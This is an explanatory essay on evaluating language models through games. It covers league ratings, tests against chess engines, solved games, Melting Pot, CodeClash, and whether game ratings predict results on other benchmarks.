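A league's ratings measure only the differences in strength between its members. If every model became 200 points stronger, they would beat each other about as often as before, and their ratings would hardly change.

Game Arena's chess ratings mean little outside their own table. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, o3 and GPT-5.2 were rated 1297, 1009 and 933 in the first study and 1215, 931 and 831 in the later one. The tables use different models as their zero point, DeepSeek V3.2 in the first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the second, so the lower ratings don't mean that the three models got worse. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and o3 was almost the same in both tables, at 288 and 284 points.

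Keeping old models in the league helps measure progress. Plomecka and colleagues tie their ten-game scale to 15 unchanged models. On that scale, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rating of 424 and the older GPT-5.5 has 284, which predicts that Carbon would score about 69% against it. But this measures progress only relative to other language models, which may share the same weaknesses.

### Playing against chess engines

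A chess engine can stay the same for decades. It also costs almost nothing to run, so the main expense of testing a model against one is the model's moves. In Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon's chess moves cost about 16 cents each, and games averaged 42 moves per side. At that length, 100 games against each of five engine settings would cost about $3,400. The same test would cost about $44 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

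Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues converted their models' results against Stockfish into outside ratings by interpolating between reference ratings from CCRL, a project that rates engines by playing them against each other. The method works best when a model beats some of Stockfish's strength settings and loses to others. If a model loses all 40 games against the weakest setting, which is rated 1320, its rating is below about 880 with 95% confidence, but ratings of 800 and zero would both fit the results. Similarly, if a model wins every game against the strongest setting, the results give only a lower limit on its rating.

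The engine's own rating is also uncertain. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stockfish's 21 skill levels work by making the engine deliberately pick inferior moves, more often at lower levels, rather than by limiting how far it looks ahead. Level 0 has a rating of about 1320, level 5 about 2204 and level 20 at least 3200, but these figures change with the version, the hardware and the time allowed. A weakened engine also makes different mistakes from a weak human player, so a model could do well against it by waiting for a sudden blunder.

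The ratings of these levels come from games Stockfish played against itself. Chess programmers have long found that improvements measured in self-play tend to shrink against other engines. Two versions of one program share most of their knowledge, so the newer one may be unusually good at exploiting the mistakes that only the older one still makes. A rating gap between two Stockfish settings may therefore overstate how differently they would perform against a language model.

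### What o3's chess rating measured

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used a different engine, Komodo's Dragon 1. Its lowest skill level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds about 125 points. This makes it more useful than Stockfish for weak players.

Before the games against the engine, each model played 30 games against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of these games on average, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. Reasoning models won 45.4%, and o3 at medium effort won all 30. The random player had a rating of about −122 on the engine's scale.

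Against the engine, o3 at low effort had an estimated rating of 758, while Chess.com users average 611. But its results don't fit a single rating well. It scored 71.9% against level 5, whose rating is 750, and 3% against level 10, whose rating is 1375. Separately, these results imply ratings of about 950 and 805, including a 35-point correction for always playing Black. The combined estimate is lower than both, so o3 must have done worse against the weaker levels than the Elo formula predicts.

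Technical failures are a possible reason, because Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts and similar errors as losses in games against the engine. A model that loses 10% of its games this way can't score more than 90% against anyone, and a 90% score against a 250-rated opponent implies a rating of only about 630. The engine's levels may also be unevenly spaced.

The harness affects results here as much as it does in a league. In the basic setup, models have to request the board and the list of legal moves before playing. When the prompt included both, o4-mini at low reasoning effort scored 96.7% against the random player, up from 73.3%.

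### Chess ratings from different papers

Frisoni and colleagues reviewed research on chess language models and found only five papers that estimated a rating. No two used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games. The table shows the methods from all five papers, one of which used two.

| Opponents | Games | Rating system |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish levels 0 to 5 | 1,000 per level | Elo |
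| Stockfish levels 0 to 2 | 100 per level | Elo |
| Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5 | 100 per level | Glicko-2 |
| People on Lichess | About 150 in total | Glicko-2 |
| Eight versions of three engines | 400 per opponent | BayesElo |
| One other chess model | 1,000 | BayesElo |

Glicko-2 extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is, and BayesElo fits all the results at once. With enough games, both usually give ratings close to Elo's, so the choice of opponents probably matters more than the choice of rating system. Human opponents give the most direct comparison with human ratings, but their games take a long time to collect, and people who choose to play an unknown program may not be typical players.

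One model in the review has only 50 million parameters and a rating of about 1300, while o3 is rated 758. Subtracting these ratings is meaningless because the first comes from Stockfish levels and the second from Dragon levels on the Chess.com scale. If they were on the same scale, the gap would predict that the smaller model scores about 96% against o3. The only way to find out how it would score is to have the two models play each other.

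Rules about illegal moves also change the result. Frisoni and colleagues' own model lost immediately if it made an illegal move, while Game Arena allows three retries. When software restricted the same model to legal moves, its score against Stockfish level 0 rose from 69.7% to 78.1%, equivalent to about 76 rating points.

Engines are also easy to train against because a program can play unlimited games against them. Even without such training, a researcher can select models that do well against one engine. Frisoni and colleagues combined the best five of ten smaller models, judged mainly by their play against Stockfish level 0, and then tested the result against the same engine. This may be a sensible way to choose good players, but testing against other engines would better show whether the advantage carries over. A more extreme case would be a program trained only to find one engine's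 weaknesses, like the adversaries that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs.

### Solved games

For some games, an organiser can grade moves without an opponent. Four in a Row, in which players drop pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, is small enough for a computer to work out whether any position is a win, a draw or a loss if both sides play perfectly. A move is a mistake if it turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. The share of a model's moves that are mistakes doesn't depend on which other models enter.

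Plomecka and colleagues list how far each game in their ten-game league has been solved. The first player can force a win in Four in a Row, and perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. But checkers is only weakly solved, meaning researchers know the result from the starting position and a strategy that secures it, not the best move in every position. Chess is solved only for endgames with up to seven pieces. Two-player limit poker is essentially solved, but Game Arena uses the no-limit version, which remains unsolved.

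Known solutions also show that competition does not always prevent saturation. Two perfect players would each win 40 of their 80 games of Four in a Row, because whoever went first would always win. In checkers, they would draw every game. Their ratings would be equal, and no future model could consistently beat either of them. A league that uses a solved game therefore has a highest possible level of play, even if its rating scale has no upper limit.

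Grading moves against the game's solution misses some practical skills. The second player in Four in a Row starts in a losing position, so no reply counts as a mistake until the first player makes one. A good player would choose replies that are difficult to answer, but the grader would score them the same as replies that lose immediately. The grader could reward moves that delay defeat, though the longest defence isn't always the hardest for an imperfect opponent to beat.

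For ordinary chess positions, an engine can provide approximate grades. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much each move reduced a model's chance of winning. Stockfish's evaluation $c$, in hundredths of a pawn, gives a winning chance of

$$W = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368c}}$$

percent. A move that lowers this by at least 30 percentage points is a blunder, and a drop of 20 to 30 points is a mistake. By this measure, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 11.2% for o4-mini at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort.

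These rates depend on the positions a model reaches. Losing a piece worth three pawns in an even position lowers the winning chance from 50% to about 25%, which counts as a mistake. If the player is already ten pawns ahead, losing the same piece only lowers the chance from about 98% to 93%, and the software doesn't flag it. A model that quickly builds a winning position against a weak opponent can then play carelessly with little effect on its error rate. Giving all models the same positions would make the comparison fairer.

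A solved game is easy to train for because the solution provides unlimited positions with correct answers. A model could do well on hidden positions without learning to plan in other games, much as the small model KinGPT learned to solve new chess puzzles but little else. Known solutions are therefore excellent for checking whether a league leader plays a game correctly, but doing well on that check is weak evidence of general ability.

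### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

Most real situations have no known correct play, and some require cooperation as well as competition. DeepMind released Melting Pot in 2021 to test whether agents trained by reinforcement learning could handle unfamiliar agents. Developers train their agents in a simulated world however they like. The test then places those agents in the same world with a background population of agents that the organisers trained separately.

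The score is the average reward of the developer's agents, excluding the background population. In some tests the developer's agents are the majority and have to cope with a few visitors, while in others they are the visitors and have to fit in with an established group. In one world, for example, players gather apples that grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. Agents trained together could learn to divide the work but might do badly among strangers who never clean.

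The first version had more than 80 test scenarios. Its main finding was that agents could earn high rewards in training and still have weaknesses that appeared with unfamiliar agents, as in the laser-tag experiments described earlier. A second version in 2022 had more than 250 scenarios. In a 2023 public contest, several entries beat the organisers' baseline agents, so it was possible to do better than the original methods.

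Designing and training good background populations takes a lot of work, but organisers can reuse them for every entrant. Reuse brings back the risk that entrants will overfit to known opponents, which organisers can reduce by keeping some populations private.

### CodeClash and a human programmer

John Yang and colleagues released CodeClash in November 2025 to test how models develop software towards a goal. Models write programs that compete in six games, including Core War, poker and RobotRumble, in which programs control teams of robots. In each of a tournament's 15 rounds, the models edit their programs and then the programs play. The models can study the results, write notes and build their own tests before the next round.

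Eight models played 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but models often failed to learn effective strategies from the game logs, and their codebases became more disorganised and repetitive over the rounds. A model could win a tournament without steadily improving, because it only had to beat rivals that had many of the same problems.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led the ranking of eight models, lost every round against a strong RobotRumble program written by a human expert. The ranking alone could not have shown this gap, so the comparison gave a much clearer idea of the model's level.

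The result is weak evidence about models in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 now ranks 35th of 39 in Game Arena's overall table, and a current model might beat the same program. Repeating the match with newer models would measure progress well if the rules and the human program stayed the same. As in CATArena, a model could win by copying or countering a program it had seen, so several unpublished human programs would make a better test.

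### Predicting results on other tests

A league's makers can also check whether its ratings predict performance outside the league. Kolasani and colleagues compared their chess ratings with scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The correlation was 0.69 (p = 0.089). These figures imply a sample of seven entries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.95. The engine tests covered only four models, so the seven entries must have included the same model at several levels of reasoning effort.

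More reasoning could improve both chess and programming, so the correlation may partly reflect the reasoning setting. It is weak evidence that a model that is better at chess than a different model would also be better at programming.

In Game Arena's larger tables, the rank correlation between chess and checkers is about 0.66 across the 39 models tested by Plomecka and colleagues. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranks 26th at chess but sixth at checkers. The correlation between chess and poker is about 0.34 for the 28 models that played both. Noise probably lowers the poker figure, since many poker ratings are close together, but chess rank is still a poor guide to poker rank among these models. If a rating transfers this unevenly between games, we need direct evidence before expecting it to predict success at business negotiations or software projects.

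A high correlation can also come from a shared cause. Suppose newer models do better at both chess and programming because developers train them on more data of every kind. If each score correlates with release date at 0.8, and nothing else connects the two scores, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. That is close to the figure for chess and LiveCodeBench.

Contamination can also make a league and a benchmark agree. A company that collects more public data may include more chess games and more solutions to old programming problems. Its models would then do better in a chess league and on a programming benchmark, even if neither measured a general ability to plan. Strong agreement between the two therefore doesn't show that either is free of contamination.

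Organisers could remove part of this problem by comparing models released at about the same time, or by using outside tasks written after the models' training ended. They could also publish their predictions before running the outside test, which would prevent them from trying many benchmarks and reporting only the one that agreed best with the league.

An experiment can provide better evidence than a correlation. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the league's games and another on the same amount of other material, then test both in the league and on unrelated tasks. If the game-trained copy rose in the league but did no better than the other copy on the unrelated tasks, its higher rating would mostly reflect practice at those games. The *GameSmith* experiments described earlier included a similar comparison on outside tasks.
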